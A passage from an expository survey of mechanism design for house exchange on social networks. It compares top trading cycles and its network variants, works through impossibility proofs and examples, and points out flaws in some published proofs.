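The organiser can limit what newcomers may take. In Zhao's example, one participant invites another, and both want a third person's house. The third person doesn't know the newcomer but prefers the newcomer's house to the inviter's. The organiser has to forbid the newcomer and the third person from exchanging houses, even though both want to, because otherwise the inviter would not have invited the newcomer. Deciding which exchanges to forbid is harder than deciding whom to pay, and the diffusion critical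 tree, which is enough for selling one item, turned out not to be enough for exchanging items.

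## Invitations without money: why house exchange breaks down, 2020 to 2023

*Barter Exchange via Friends’ Friends* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first mechanism that encourages invitations by limiting which houses newcomers may choose. Its starting point is websites such as GoSwap, whose members exchange houses in pairs. When two members can't agree on a swap, a friend of theirs who hasn't joined might make a three-way exchange possible, if the site allowed one. Invitations can therefore benefit the inviter without any added reward, and the organiser only has to prevent the cases where they hurt the inviter.

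In this model, links are mutual, and a person's descendants are everyone for whom she is a critical parent. Each person points to her favourite remaining house among her own, her neighbours' and her descendants', and the people in each cycle trade and leave, as in TTC. Access to her descendants' houses is her reward for telling others about the exchange.

Suppose the organiser knows Ida, Ida knows Jan, and Jan knows Kay. Ida likes Kay's house best, then Jan's. Jan likes Ida's best, then Kay's. Kay likes Ida's best, then Jan's. Under TTC, Ida and Kay swap, and Jan keeps his own house, which he likes least. If he had not invited Kay, Ida would have swapped with him. Even staying away and swapping privately with Kay would have been better for him. Under the new rule, Kay may not ask for Ida's house, so she asks for Jan's. Jan asks for Ida's and Ida asks for Kay's, so all three trade. Ida and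 Jan get their first choice and Kay gets her second.

Zheng and colleagues offered a proof that their rule makes people report truthfully in any network with mutual links. But *Truthful and Stable One-sided Matching on Networks* (Yang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with Zheng and colleagues' paper, lists the same rule as truthful only on trees, where a single route leads to each person. The proof covers what people gain by hiding a friend who has no other way into the market, but not what they gain by hiding a friend who will hear the news from somebody else.

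### A chain of three

Kawasaki and colleagues proved that when links can be one-way, no mechanism can keep all the good properties of TTC. Their proof uses the same chain of people with slightly different rankings. The moderator knows only Ida, Ida can invite Jan, and Jan can invite Kay.

| Person | Ranking of houses, by owner | Gets under TTC | Gets under TTC if Jan hides Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
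| Ida | Kay, Jan, own | Kay's | Jan's |
| Jan | Kay, Ida, own | own | Ida's |
| Kay | Ida, own, Jan | Ida's | own |

If everybody joins, Ida and Kay swap houses because each wants the other's, and Jan keeps his own. If Jan doesn't invite Kay, Ida's best remaining option is Jan's house, so she swaps with him.

So far this is a fault of TTC only. Ma's theorem, that only TTC is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, extends it to any mechanism with these properties. Suppose a mechanism has all three in markets with invitations. Once the invitations are fixed, the connected agents form an ordinary housing market. The mechanism still has the three properties there, so it must produce the TTC allocation. This holds whether or not Jan invites Kay, so the mechanism produces the two allocations in the table, and Jan gains by hiding Kay.

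Yang and colleagues prove the result without Ma's theorem, as does *Housing Market on Networks* (Song, Yang and Zhao, 2023). Suppose Jan now prefers his own house to Kay's, so that he wants only Ida's. Only two allocations are then both efficient and individually rational, one in which Ida swaps with Kay and one in which she swaps with Jan. Either choice gives someone a reason to lie. If the mechanism chooses the swap with Kay, Jan can hide Kay and get Ida's house. If it chooses the swap with Jan, Ida can claim that she would rather keep her own house than take his. The swap with Kay is then the only efficient allocation that leaves nobody worse off, so Ida gets her first choice.

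Three people are the smallest group in which this can happen. With two, anyone who hides the other has nobody left to trade with.

An organiser might give up efficiency and ask only that people who know each other have no reason to object. Kawasaki and colleagues show that even a very weak version of this requirement is impossible to meet. The weak version requires that nobody ends up with a worse house than their own, and that no two people, one of whom can invite the other, would both gain by swapping their original houses instead.

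Suppose Ida can invite both Jan and Kay, and Jan can also invite Kay. Ida and Jan each want only Kay's house. Kay likes Jan's house best, then Ida's, then her own. If Ida invites both, Jan and Kay will object unless they can swap with each other, so the mechanism has to let them, and Ida keeps her own house. If Ida invites only Kay, Kay's only possible partner is Ida, and the mechanism has to let them swap. Ida therefore gains by not inviting Jan. The example depends on one-way links, because if Kay could invite Jan, Ida couldn't keep him out.

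### How many people lose when a market grows

In these examples one newcomer hurts one person. Kumar, Manocha and Ortega (2020), in *On the Integration of Shapley–Scarf Markets*, studied how many people can lose when whole markets merge. They compared what people get when each community runs TTC separately and when all communities run it together. Many real markets are separate. Australian tenants can swap homes only within their constituency and with tenants of the same housing provider. American hospitals arrange most kidney exchanges locally, although by one estimate central clearinghouses could raise the number of transplants by up to 63 per cent.

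In the main example, a community of three merges with a community of four. Before the merger, each community trades in a single cycle, and everybody gets their first choice except one person in each, who gets their second. These two most want each other's houses. After the merger they swap, which breaks both cycles. The other five keep their own houses, which are between two and six places lower on their lists than the houses they got before the merger.

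When k communities with n people in total merge, as many as n − k people can lose. If more lost, everyone in some community would lose and could go back to trading among themselves, but TTC never leaves such a blocking group. If communities of 60, 30 and 10 people merge, up to 97 of the 100 can lose, and people can get houses that are on average almost 50 places lower on their lists than before.

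These are worst cases. If people's rankings are random and independent, everyone gains on average, and people from small communities gain most. In the same merger, people from the community of 60 can expect a house about 2 places higher on their lists, compared with about 6 places for the community of 30 and about 16 for the community of 10. In simulations with 25 to 100 people in two to five communities, between 14 and 22 per cent of people lost and between 54 and 76 per cent gained.

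Similar tastes also limit how many people can lose from a merger. Suppose the rankings within each community are so alike that in every round of TTC people point to at most two different houses. Every cycle within a community then has one or two members. At least one member of each cycle doesn't lose from the merger, because if they all lost, they would form a blocking group. So at most half of any community can lose.

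Song and colleagues cite this work as showing that more than half of participants prefer what TTC gives them in a smaller market, but that is true only for particular rankings. Most people who lose from a larger market can't prevent it, because only a critical parent can keep others out. Even a critical parent would have to know the other rankings to foresee the loss. Someone who knows nothing about them can expect to gain by inviting everyone. But strategy-proofness requires that nobody regrets an invitation even if she knows everything.

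### When TTC still works

Kawasaki and colleagues also showed that TTC remains strategy-proof exactly when nobody who ranks truthfully gains by hiding friends. Suppose Jan hides a friend and also gives a false ranking. If he corrects only the ranking, the same people take part as before, so he is in an ordinary housing market, where ranking truthfully is a best choice, and the correction can't hurt him. Under the condition, inviting his friend as well can't hurt him either, so telling the whole truth is at least as good for him as lying about both.

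One condition on tastes is that the set of possible rankings is acyclic, meaning that whenever one ranking puts house a above b and b above c, all of them put a above c. The houses then fall into levels of one or two. Everyone agrees on the order of the levels, and people can disagree only about which of two houses on the same level is better. With five houses, for example, two might be on the top level, one on the middle and two on the bottom.

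When the rankings are acyclic, nobody will exchange a house for one from a lower level, so the owners of two houses on the same level can trade only with each other. Newcomers with other houses can't compete for either house, so the owners lose nothing by inviting them. If the rankings are not acyclic, there is always some network in which somebody gains by hiding a friend under top trading cycles (TTC). But acyclic rankings allow few trades. In the example with five houses, at most two pairs can swap.

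This condition applies only to TTC. When the possible rankings are limited, Ma's theorem may no longer hold, and another mechanism might do better. In ordinary housing markets with single-peaked rankings, for instance, Bade's crawler mechanism also has all three properties. Kawasaki and colleagues leave open whether a similar mechanism works with invitations.

The other condition concerns the network. If there are at least three people and they may have any ranking, TTC is strategy-proof exactly when the moderator has a direct link to everyone. Nobody can then keep anyone else out. If even one person depends on an invitation, there are rankings for which somebody gains by withholding an invitation. By Ma's theorem, a mechanism with all three properties exists under exactly the same condition.

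### Trading on a tree

Kawasaki and colleagues therefore turned to networks in which each person can hear about the market from only one other. Such a network is a tree with the moderator at the top. Their example is a university, where news passes from the president to the deans, then to the heads of laboratories, then to other staff. A person's parent is the one who can invite them, and their descendants are everyone below them in the tree.

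Their mechanism, Modified TTC, lets each person point only to their own house, their parent's, or a descendant's. If the links are mutual, this is the same as Zheng and colleagues' rule on a tree. The following example has five people.

| Person | Invited by | Ranking, by owner | Gets under Modified TTC | Would get under TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | moderator | Mia, Jan, Kay, Leo, own | Mia's | Kay's |
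| Jan | Ida | Mia, Ida, own | own | Mia's |
| Kay | Ida | Leo, Jan, Ida, own | Ida's | Ida's |
| Leo | Kay | Mia, own | own | own |
| Mia | Kay | Jan, Kay, own | Kay's | Jan's |

1. Ida points to Mia's house and Kay to Leo's. Jan and Mia want each other's houses but are on different branches, so Jan points to Ida's and Mia to Kay's. Leo can't ask for Mia's house, because Kay invited them both and neither is above the other. He points to his own and leaves.
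2. Kay now turns to her next choice, Jan's house, but she may not ask for it either, so she points to Ida's. Ida, Mia and Kay form a cycle and trade.
3. Jan is alone and keeps his house.

The rule forbids some good trades. Jan and Mia would both get their first choice by swapping houses. Kay and Leo would gain, and Mia would lose nothing, if Kay took Leo's house, Leo took Mia's and Mia took Kay's.

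TTC lets Jan and Mia swap, and Ida then gets Kay's house, her third choice. But if Ida doesn't invite Kay, Leo and Mia don't join either. Jan is then the only person she can trade with, and she gets his house, her second choice. Modified TTC removes her reason to leave Kay out by not letting Jan and Mia swap.

The mechanism is strategy-proof because people can ask for a descendant's house however far down it is, but can move up only one step at a time. In every trade, therefore, one person takes a descendant's house, and everyone on the line between them, including that descendant, moves into their own parent's house. In the example, Ida takes Mia's house, Mia moves up to Kay's and Kay moves up to Ida's.

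Reporting a false ranking doesn't help, because the mechanism is TTC with the forbidden houses moved below each person's own. To see why hiding people doesn't help either, suppose Kay invites only some of the people she could and gets a better house than her own.

- If it belongs to one of her descendants, everyone on the line between them is in a branch that she did invite. None of them can ask for a house in the hidden branches, so Kay could have made the same trade with everybody present.
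- If it belongs to her parent, somebody above her is taking a house from her or from one of her descendants. With everybody present, that person may prefer a house in one of the hidden branches. But the line up from there also passes through Kay, so she still gets her parent's house.

A parent and child never have a reason to object together, because each can point to the other while both are in the market. However, longer trades are rare, because everyone in them except the person at the top must prefer their parent's house to all the houses further down. In Yang and colleagues' simulations on random trees, the rule did hardly better than one that lets people choose only from their neighbours' houses.

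In the chain of three from the impossibility proof, Modified TTC does not let Kay ask for Ida's house, so Kay keeps her own, and Ida and Jan swap. Jan has no reason to hide Kay, because he gets the same house he could have got by hiding her. But the outcome is not efficient, because if Jan took Kay's house and Kay took Ida's, both would have their first choice and Ida would still have Jan's.

### Why the critical tree fails

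Most networks are not trees, so auctions for networks use the diffusion critical tree, which places each person directly below their nearest critical parent. Kawasaki and colleagues show why running Modified TTC on that tree doesn't work.

Suppose the moderator knows Ida, Ida can invite Jan and Kay, and either of them can invite Leo. Neither Jan nor Kay alone can keep Leo out, so he is directly below Ida in the critical tree. Ida likes Leo's house best, then Jan's. Leo likes Ida's best, then Kay's. Jan wants only Ida's house, and Kay wants only Leo's. Ida and Leo swap, and Jan keeps his own house.

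If Jan doesn't invite Leo, Leo still hears about the exchange from Kay. But Kay is now his critical parent, so the tree places him below her. He is no longer allowed to ask for Ida's house, so he swaps with Kay. Ida then swaps with Jan, who gets the house he wanted.

Jan would gain nothing from this in the information diffusion mechanism. The amount he pays or receives depends on the highest bids outside certain branches, and Leo's bid counts in the same way wherever Leo is among the others. In house exchange, a person's place in the tree determines whom they may trade with, so Jan gains by moving a rival to another branch.

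Zheng and colleagues' rule has the same weakness. It lets people choose from their real neighbours, but it defines their descendants by critical parents. Suppose all the links in the last example are mutual and Leo also knows Mia. Ida likes Kay's house best, then Jan's. Jan wants only Ida's, Leo only Kay's, and Mia only Leo's. Kay likes Mia's best, then Ida's. Leo and Mia could also hear the news through Jan, so they are not Kay's descendants. Kay therefore may not ask for Mia's house, and she swaps with Ida. If Jan doesn't invite Leo, both Leo and Mia become Kay's descendants. Kay then takes Mia's house, Mia takes Leo's and Leo takes Kay's, which leaves Ida free to swap with Jan. Jan gets the house he wants because hiding Leo lets Kay ask for one she prefers.

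### Vacant houses and existing tenants

Housing offices usually have empty homes to give away, and some applicants have no home to exchange. *Strategy-Proof House Allocation with Existing Tenants over Social Networks* (You, Dierks and colleagues, 2022) adds both to the model. Without a network, the standard mechanism is called "You request my house, I get your turn". People are placed in an order, and the first asks for her favourite house. If it is vacant, she moves in, and any house she leaves becomes vacant. If somebody lives there, that tenant moves to the front of the order and chooses first. If the requests form a cycle, its members trade. Tenants can therefore look for a better home without risking the one they have, unlike the students who had to give up their rooms to enter the draw.

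Suppose a tenant invites a newcomer, and both want the only vacant house. If the newcomer chooses first, the tenant would have done better not to invite them. You et al. therefore let people closer to the moderator choose earlier. This mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when the moderator has a direct link to every existing tenant, though newcomers can be any number of invitations away. Newcomers have no house for others to ask for, so they never move to the front of the order and always choose after the person who invited them.

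This condition is far easier to meet than requiring a direct link to everyone. A university with a list of its current tenants could ask them to tell other people about its empty rooms.

If some tenants also have to be invited, a new problem arises even on a tree. A reasonable organiser would not want a house to stand empty while somebody prefers it to their own. A simplified version of You and colleagues' example has four tenants and one vacant house. The organiser knows tenants 1 and 2, tenant 1 can invite 3, and tenant 2 can invite 4. Tenants 3 and 4 both want the vacant house, 1 wants 4's house, and 2 wants 3's.

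If tenant 3 gets the vacant house, tenant 2 has to get 3's old one, since it would otherwise stand empty, and tenant 1 gets nothing. If 1 had not invited 3, the vacant house would have gone to 4, and 1 would have got 4's. If the mechanism instead gives the vacant house to 4, 2 has the same reason not to invite 4. So no strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism can guarantee that such houses are put to use.

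You et al. settle for a weaker guarantee, which covers only houses that are vacant from start to finish. Their mechanism for trees uses the same order, but each person may choose only a house that is vacant at the time, their own house, a child's house, or the house of an ancestor who is waiting for them. An ancestor is waiting for them if each person on the line between them has asked for the next one's house.

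Suppose 1 and 3 want each other's houses, 2 wants 4's, and 4 wants the vacant one. Tenant 1 asks for 3's house, so 3 moves to the front, asks for 1's, and they swap. Tenant 2 then asks for 4's house, so 4 moves to the front and takes the vacant house, and 2 moves into 4's old one. In the earlier example with the conflict, 1 and 2 can't ask for the houses they want, so they settle for their own before 3 moves out, and 3's old house stays empty.

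Simpler combinations do worse. If an organiser gives vacant houses only to newcomers and lets the tenants trade by Modified TTC, some houses may stay empty although tenants would like them. If people in Modified TTC can also point to vacant houses, they have a reason to stall. Suppose a tenant wants the house of somebody on another branch who is about to move. She can't ask for it while its owner is there, so if she is honest she may have to settle for her own house and leave the market. If she pretends to want her child's house, she may stay in the market until the house she wants is free. In You and colleagues' mechanism, the order fixes when she first chooses, and asking for a child's house can't get her anything better than that house or the choices she already had.

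### A looser rule for trees

Zhang and Tang (2023), in *A Strategy-proof Mechanism For Networked Housing Markets*, tried to allow more trades on trees by letting people ask for any ancestor's or descendant's house, not just a parent's. People whom the organiser invites directly choose among their own group's houses and those of their descendants. If two people on the same line want the same house, a priority rule decides who may ask for it. If the owner is above both, the inviter has priority. If the owner is below both, the invitee does. If the owner is between them, priority depends on which of them the owner's own wishes lead to.

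In the chain of three from the impossibility proof, Ida and Jan both want Kay's house. If Ida got it, Jan would hide Kay, so Jan has priority and Ida asks for Jan's house instead. Kay asks for Ida's house, so all three trade. Ida gets the same house as under Modified TTC, and Jan and Kay each get their first choice. On random trees, Zhang and Tang's mechanism let more people change houses than Modified TTC or You and colleagues' mechanism, and it moved people further up their preference lists.

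These simulations assume that people report the truth. Zhang and Tang claim to prove that they will, and also that no group of people on one line down from the organiser could do better by trading among themselves. The two claims can't both be true. If everybody is on one line, the second claim implies that the result is in the strict core, so it must be the TTC allocation. In the chain of three, Jan would then gain by hiding Kay.

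The first claim fails because the priority rule applies only when two people ask for the same house in the same round. Suppose Ida can invite Jan, who can invite Kay and Leo. Ida likes Kay's house best, then Jan's. Jan likes Leo's best, then Ida's. Kay wants only Ida's, and Leo wants to keep his own. In the first round, Jan asks for Leo's house, so the priority rule doesn't stop Ida and Kay from swapping. Leo keeps his house, and Jan is left with his own. If Jan doesn't invite Kay, he still can't get Leo's house, but he can swap with Ida. He could also have blocked Kay by asking for Ida's house in the first round.

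Modified TTC and the mechanism by You et al. let Jan swap with Ida even if he invites Kay and asks for Leo's house first. Under both mechanisms, Kay can't trade with Ida unless Jan is part of the trade.

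## Mechanisms that work on any network, 2022 to 2025

Modified TTC is safe on a tree, but few acquaintance networks are trees, because friends tend to have friends in common. Most people could therefore hear of a market from several others. In 2022 researchers at ShanghaiTech University began to design house exchanges in which nobody loses by inviting friends, whatever the shape of the network. The researchers assume that links are mutual.

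The impossibility holds even when all links are mutual. In the chain where Ida knows Jan and Jan knows Kay, it makes no difference whether Kay also knows Jan, because she can't hear of the market until he tells her. Yang and colleagues use such a chain with mutual links in their impossibility proof.

Kawasaki and colleagues' other impossibility result, about objections from pairs of acquaintances, does depend on one-way links. When links are mutual, a very simple mechanism rules out such objections.

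### Trading only with neighbours

Swap With Neighbors is a version of TTC in which everyone points to their favourite house among their own and those of their neighbours who are still in the market. The people in each cycle trade and leave, and the rest point again.

In an example by Song and colleagues, four agents are connected in a line, 1–2–3–4. Agents 2 and 3 want each other's houses, and so do 1 and 4. Everyone prefers their own house to the remaining two. Agents 2 and 3 swap. Agents 1 and 4 don't know each other, so they keep their own houses.

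As with Modified TTC, a false ranking doesn't help anyone, because the forbidden houses move below each agent's own. Hiding a friend doesn't help either. If the friend hears of the market from somebody else, the only effect is that the agent who hid him can no longer ask for his house, which is the same as ranking it too low. If he doesn't hear of it, he stays out, and so does everyone who depended on him to hear of it. These people are linked to the rest of the market only through the agent who hid them. They could never have formed a cycle with the others without her, so they were not competing with her for anyone's house. By hiding them she only loses the chance to trade with them.

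Swap With Neighbors is also what Yang and colleagues call stable under complete components. A complete component is a group of agents who are all neighbours of one another. Stability means that no such group can trade the houses its members brought so that one of them gains and none loses. Swap With Neighbors is stable for the same reason that TTC leaves no blocking group, since everyone in a complete component can ask for any house in it.

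The strength of this guarantee depends on the network. If everyone knows everyone, every group is a complete component, and the guarantee is the strict core. On a tree, no three people all know one another, so the guarantee covers only single agents and pairs, which Modified TTC already achieved.

### Leave and Share

In the line of four, agents 1 and 4 can't swap because they are connected only through 2 and 3. Once 2 and 3 have traded, they no longer care what happens to the other houses, so they could introduce their remaining friends to each other. Yang and colleagues built a mechanism called Leave and Share on this observation.

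1. The mechanism orders the participants by distance, meaning the number of links on the shortest route from the initial participants, whom the moderator reaches directly. It breaks ties at random.
2. The first person in this order starts a chain. She points to her favourite among her own house and her neighbours'. The owner of that house does the same, and so on. Everyone in the chain may also point to the starter's house, even if they don't know her.
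3. When somebody points back to a member of the chain, the people from that member onwards form a cycle, trade and leave. The last person still in the chain then chooses again. This continues until the chain is empty.
4. All remaining neighbours of the people who left in this round become neighbours of one another. The next person in the order starts a new chain.

Suppose the moderator knows agent 2 in the line of four. Agent 2 points to 3, who points back, so they swap items and leave. Their remaining neighbours, 1 and 4, become neighbours of each other and also swap, so all four get their first choice.

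Yang and colleagues also work through a market with nine agents, in which the moderator knows only agent 1. In the table, each house is numbered by its owner, and each agent's ranking stops at their own house. The columns for the other two mechanisms show the results of applying their rules to the same market.

| Agent | Neighbours | Ranking | Swap With Neighbors | Leave and Share | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
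| 1 | 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 5, 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 7 | 8, 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6, 9 | 5, 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 6, 9, 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 4, 1, 8, 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 8, 3, 6, 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 9, 5, 1, 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 7, 4, 6, 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The first chain runs from agent 1 to 2, 4, 5 and then 6, who points back to 4. Agents 4, 5 and 6 trade and leave. Agent 2 chooses again and points to 3. Agent 3 can't have the houses of 8 or 4, so he points to agent 1, who started the chain, and 1, 2 and 3 trade. Agents 7, 8 and 9 were not neighbours, but each was a neighbour of somebody who left, so they now become neighbours and all three get their first choice. Under Swap With Neighbors, only 4, 5 and 6 would have traded.

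### Why nobody gains by waiting or hiding friends

The people who leave can safely share their neighbours because nothing the others do later can change which houses they received. The people who remain are a greater risk, because sharing gives better choices to those who trade late and so gives everyone a reason to wait.

Suppose the moderator knows only agent 1 in the line of four. Agent 1 starts. Her only neighbour is agent 2, whose house she doesn't want, so she keeps her own and leaves. If she could stay until 2 and 3 had gone, she could swap with 4. She might try to stay by pretending to want 2's house. Agent 2 then joins the chain and points to 3, who points back, and they swap houses and leave. But new links form only when the chain is empty, and agent 1 is still in it, so she has to choose now and keeps her own house.

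She would need a later place in the order, but she can't get one when the order depends on distance from the initial participants. Her own distance depends on other people's invitations. Her invitations affect only the places of people further out, because the shortest route to anyone as close as she is, or closer, can't run through her. If the order instead depended on how many friends each person reports, people could hide friends to choose later.

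Zhang and Tang point out that someone with several routes into a market may be selective about whose invitation to accept. A person who ignored an invitation from a close friend of the moderator and accepted one from further out would choose an item later. Yang and colleagues' model leaves out this way of waiting because it counts an invitation as soon as the inviter reports it.

Hiding friends doesn't help Jan either. The people whom only he can bring in can't become anyone else's neighbours until he has left, and no chain can reach them until he is in it. So before his turn, the others make the same trades as they would without these people. He can then get any house he could have got by hiding them, because the owners of the other houses can't point to the people behind him.

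Sharing can still harm a third person. Suppose the moderator knows Ida, who likes her own house best and knows Jan and Kay. Jan also knows Leo. Jan likes Kay's house best, then Leo's, while Kay and Leo each want only Jan's. Under Swap With Neighbors, Jan and Leo swap. Under Leave and Share, Ida leaves first, which makes Jan and Kay neighbours. They swap, and Leo keeps his own house. Leo can't prevent this, so it doesn't affect the incentives. But it means Leave and Share is better than Swap With Neighbors only on average.

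### How much sharing gains

Yang and colleagues estimated the average gain by simulation. They drew one set of rankings at random and generated random networks of 50 people in which each pair is linked with the same probability, with 100 networks for each probability from 0.02 to 1. They measured the average number of places people move up their own lists, from the house they started with to the one they end up with.

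On a complete network, Leave and Share, Swap With Neighbors and TTC give the same result, and when nearly everyone knows everyone they give almost the same result. When links are very rare, neither Leave and Share nor Swap With Neighbors achieves much. At intermediate densities, Leave and Share does better than Swap With Neighbors and approaches the TTC result at a much lower density of links.

The advantage is larger on networks that look more like real ones. Yang and colleagues tested networks of 5 to 50 people who form many clusters, and small-world networks of 50 people with 5 to 50 expected neighbours each. Leave and Share did much better on both than on evenly random networks with the same share of links. Yang and colleagues suggest that clusters make sharing more efficient. A small-world network also stays connected when it has few links, so repeated sharing can introduce everyone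 who is left to each other.

On random trees, Modified TTC barely improves on Swap With Neighbors. Leave and Share moved people up their lists much further than either, and the difference grew with the size of the tree. In trees with few branches, though, a person who leaves has few neighbours to introduce to each other, so Leave and Share is only about as good as Modified TTC. It helps more in trees with many end points, because it links people on different branches, whom Modified TTC never lets trade.

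Zhang and Tang ran their own comparison on 50 random trees of each size and counted how many people changed houses, which would matter to an organiser who charges for each exchange. Leave and Share again led to more moves than Modified TTC, but fewer than the mechanism by You and colleagues, which works only on trees.

TTC is not an upper limit on the measure Yang and colleagues use, although they treat it as one in these comparisons. In the market with nine agents, people move up 8 places in total under Swap With Neighbors, 20 under TTC and 23 under Leave and Share. TTC gives agents 2 and 5 their first choices, but this leaves agents 1 and 6 with items they like less than those they would otherwise get. TTC is Pareto efficient, but that doesn't guarantee the best average.

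The simulations also leave out much of what an organiser would want to know. The rankings are independent of one another, whereas in a real market many people would want the same few houses. The averages don't show how the gains depend on distance from the moderator, although the line of four suggests that this could matter a great deal. All four agents trade if the moderator knows agent 2, but only two do if he knows agent 1. Yang and colleagues also didn't simulate a market without invitations, so the results don't show how much the initial participants gain from them. All the networks are artificial, because they had no data on real ones.

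### Houses that friends would still exchange

Even when a mechanism prevents objections from groups of friends, friends may want to trade again afterwards. Song and colleagues show this with another line of four agents.

| Agent | Ranking | Swap With Neighbors, Leave and Share | After 2 and 3 trade again | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
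| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Agents 1 and 2 swap, and so do 3 and 4. Agents 2 and 3, who are neighbours, then hold the houses of 1 and 4, and each prefers the house the other now holds. They could not have objected in advance, because they didn't originally own these houses. This can't happen under TTC, because its allocation is in the strict core and is therefore efficient.

Song and colleagues therefore define a second property. A mechanism is optimal under complete components if no group of agents who all know one another could exchange the houses they received so that somebody gains and nobody loses. In this market, the allocation after the second trade has this property. Agents 1 and 4 would still like to exchange houses, but they do not know each other.

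An organiser can't achieve this by running Swap With Neighbors and then letting neighbours keep swapping according to their reported rankings. Suppose Ida knows Jan and Kay, who don't know each other. Ida wants only Kay's house, Kay wants only Jan's, and Jan wants only Ida's. If everyone is honest, no pair wants to swap. But if Ida claims to like Jan's house better than her own, she would swap her house for Jan's and then swap Jan's for Kay's.

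### Routes that nobody else uses

*Connected Trading Cycles* (Song, Yang and Zhao, 2023) proposed a mechanism that lets people ask for any house in the market, including strangers' houses. It decides which cycles may trade by checking how their members are connected.

1. Everyone points to their favourite house. Starting from the first person in the distance order, the mechanism follows the arrows until they form a cycle.
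2. It looks for the smallest connected group that contains the cycle and also the owner each member of the group points to. The group may include people who are not in the cycle.
3. For each member, it finds the shortest route along the links to the owner they point to. A route is exclusive if nobody else's route uses any of the same links in the same direction. If the shortest route isn't exclusive, the mechanism tries the next one.
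4. If the group consists only of the cycle and everyone has an exclusive route, the cycle trades. Otherwise one person has to give up their current favourite and point to the next house on their list, and the search starts again.

An example with five agents shows what the routes are for. The agents form the line 4–2–1–3–5, and the moderator knows only agent 1.

| Agent | Ranking | Trade between 1, 3 and 5 | Trade between 1, 2, 3 and 4 | TTC |
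|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If agent 1 doesn't invite agent 2, agent 4 doesn't join either, and agent 1 gets her first choice by trading with 3 and 5. If agent 3 doesn't invite agent 5, he gets his first choice by trading with 1, 2 and 4. A mechanism that carried out each of these trades whenever it was the only one possible would give agent 1 a reason to hide 2, or agent 3 a reason to hide 5.

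The mechanism allows the trade between 1, 3 and 5 but not the trade between 1, 2, 3 and 4, because only the second has routes that use the same link in the same direction. In the first trade, agent 1 reaches 5 through 3, agent 5 reaches 3 directly, and agent 3 reaches 1 directly. In the second, agent 1 reaches 2 directly, but agent 3 also needs the link from 1 to 2 to reach 4. Agents 2 and 4 both need the link from 2 to 1.

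With everyone present, agent 1 gets 5's house, 5 gets 3's and 3 gets 1's. If 3 hides 5, he still can't have 4's house, because his route overlaps with agent 1's. He has to ask for 1's house instead, and gets it in a trade with 1 and 2. He would have got the same house by inviting 5, so he has no reason to hide 5.

Overlapping routes matter because a person can cut any route that uses one of her links by not inviting the friend at the other end. So a person gives up a favourite only if she has no exclusive route and nobody else's route uses a link that starts with her. Such a person couldn't have removed the overlap by inviting fewer people.

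Song and colleagues conclude from the example that a truthful mechanism can allow at most one of the two trades. This doesn't quite follow, because the last column of the table gives both 1 and 3 their first choice. The TTC trade includes 1, 3, 4 and 5, and with these rankings nobody could do better by hiding a friend. But the trade depends on agent 2, who has to invite 4 and gets nothing for it. If agent 3's second choice were 2's house instead of 1's, agent 2 could hide 4 and swap with 3. The test for exclusive routes prevents such cases, but it also rules out some harmless trades.

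The mechanism works as intended in the market where 2 and 3 wanted to trade again. Agent 4 and then agent 1 give up their first choices, after which all four agents form a single cycle with exclusive routes. This produces the allocation in the column for the second trade. The mechanism also improves on Modified TTC in the chain of Ida, Jan and Kay that Kawasaki and colleagues used for their impossibility proof. Ida gives up on getting Kay's house because Jan wants it too and her route to it runs through him. Ida gets Jan's house, Jan gets Kay's and Kay gets Ida's, whereas Modified TTC would leave Kay with her own.

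These gains require more computing time. Finding the smallest connected group can mean trying every combination of the people outside the cycle, so each additional participant can double the work. The running time of Swap With Neighbors and Leave and Share grows only with the square of the number of participants.

### A friend it is better not to invite

Song and colleagues give a proof that nobody gains by lying under Connected Trading Cycles, but the mechanism fails in the following market, where the moderator knows only Ida.

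| Person | Knows | Ranking, by owner | Gets if Jan hides Kay | Gets if Jan invites Kay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Jan, Leo, Mia | Jan, own | Jan's | own |
| Jan | Ida, Kay | Leo, own | Leo's | own |
| Leo | Ida | Mia, own | Mia's | own |
| Mia | Ida | Kay, Ida, own | Ida's | own |
| Kay | Jan | Mia, own | own | own |

Without Kay, the other four form a cycle. Ida knows everybody in it, every route is exclusive, and they trade.

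If Jan invites Kay, Mia and Kay point to each other. They are connected only through Ida and Jan, so the group that the mechanism examines includes all five. Leo's route to Mia and Kay's route to Mia both use the link from Ida to Mia, so Leo and Kay both qualify to give way. Mia also qualifies, because her route to Kay overlaps with Ida's route to Jan. People outside the cycle give way first, so Leo has to give up Mia's house and leaves with his own. Jan can then no longer get Leo's house and keeps his own, which leaves Ida with nobody to trade with. After Ida and Jan have gone, nothing connects Mia and Kay, so they can't trade. Four people, including Jan, would have got better houses if he hadn't invited Kay.

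The error in the proof is the assumption that the cycle Jan would join by lying also forms when he tells the truth. Here it doesn't, because Mia asks for Ida's house only when Kay's is not available. If Kay had to give way before Leo, the trade between the other four would go ahead, so a different rule might repair the mechanism, but it would need a new proof. Without one, nobody has shown that a strategy-proof mechanism can be optimal under complete components on every network. By contrast, Swap With Neighbors and Leave and Share both provide stability under complete components.

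### One missing link

Song and colleagues also claim that these two properties are the strongest that a truthful and individually rational mechanism can have. The properties can't be extended to every connected group, because all the participants together form one. A mechanism that ruled out objections from every connected group would therefore be efficient, which is impossible for a truthful and individually rational mechanism in this setting.

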